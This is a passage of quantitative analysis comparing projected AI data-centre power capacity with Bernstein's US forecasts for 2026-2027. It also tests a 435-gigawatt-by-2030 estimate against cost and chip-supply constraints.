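Bernstein's forecast of US capacity fits the projection much better. With a six-month delay, the projection has 17 gigawatts of facility power opening worldwide in 2026. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing in 2025, and at the same share, 12.8 of those gigawatts would open there. That is 71% of Bernstein's 18 gigawatts, which appears to include data centres for ordinary computing. For 2027, the projection gives 17.8 gigawatts in the United States, or 68% of Bernstein's 26.

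Bernstein attributes the difference between its two series to the time it takes to install equipment and to a shift towards building overseas. It cites OpenAI's plans with the developer Firmus in Australia, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia. If US construction moved abroad, the projection could overstate the US share and still be right about the world total.

The same approach can test forecasts for later years. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario about Europe's role in AI, cites an estimate that AI computing would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. At $35 billion per gigawatt of facility power, growing to that level from about 28 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would cost $14 trillion. In the central projection, spending over those five years totals $6.2 trillion, and about 147 gigawatts are in service at the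 end. Europe 2031 also forecasts less than 435 gigawatts, because shortages of the machines that print the most advanced chips would slow yearly growth from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031.
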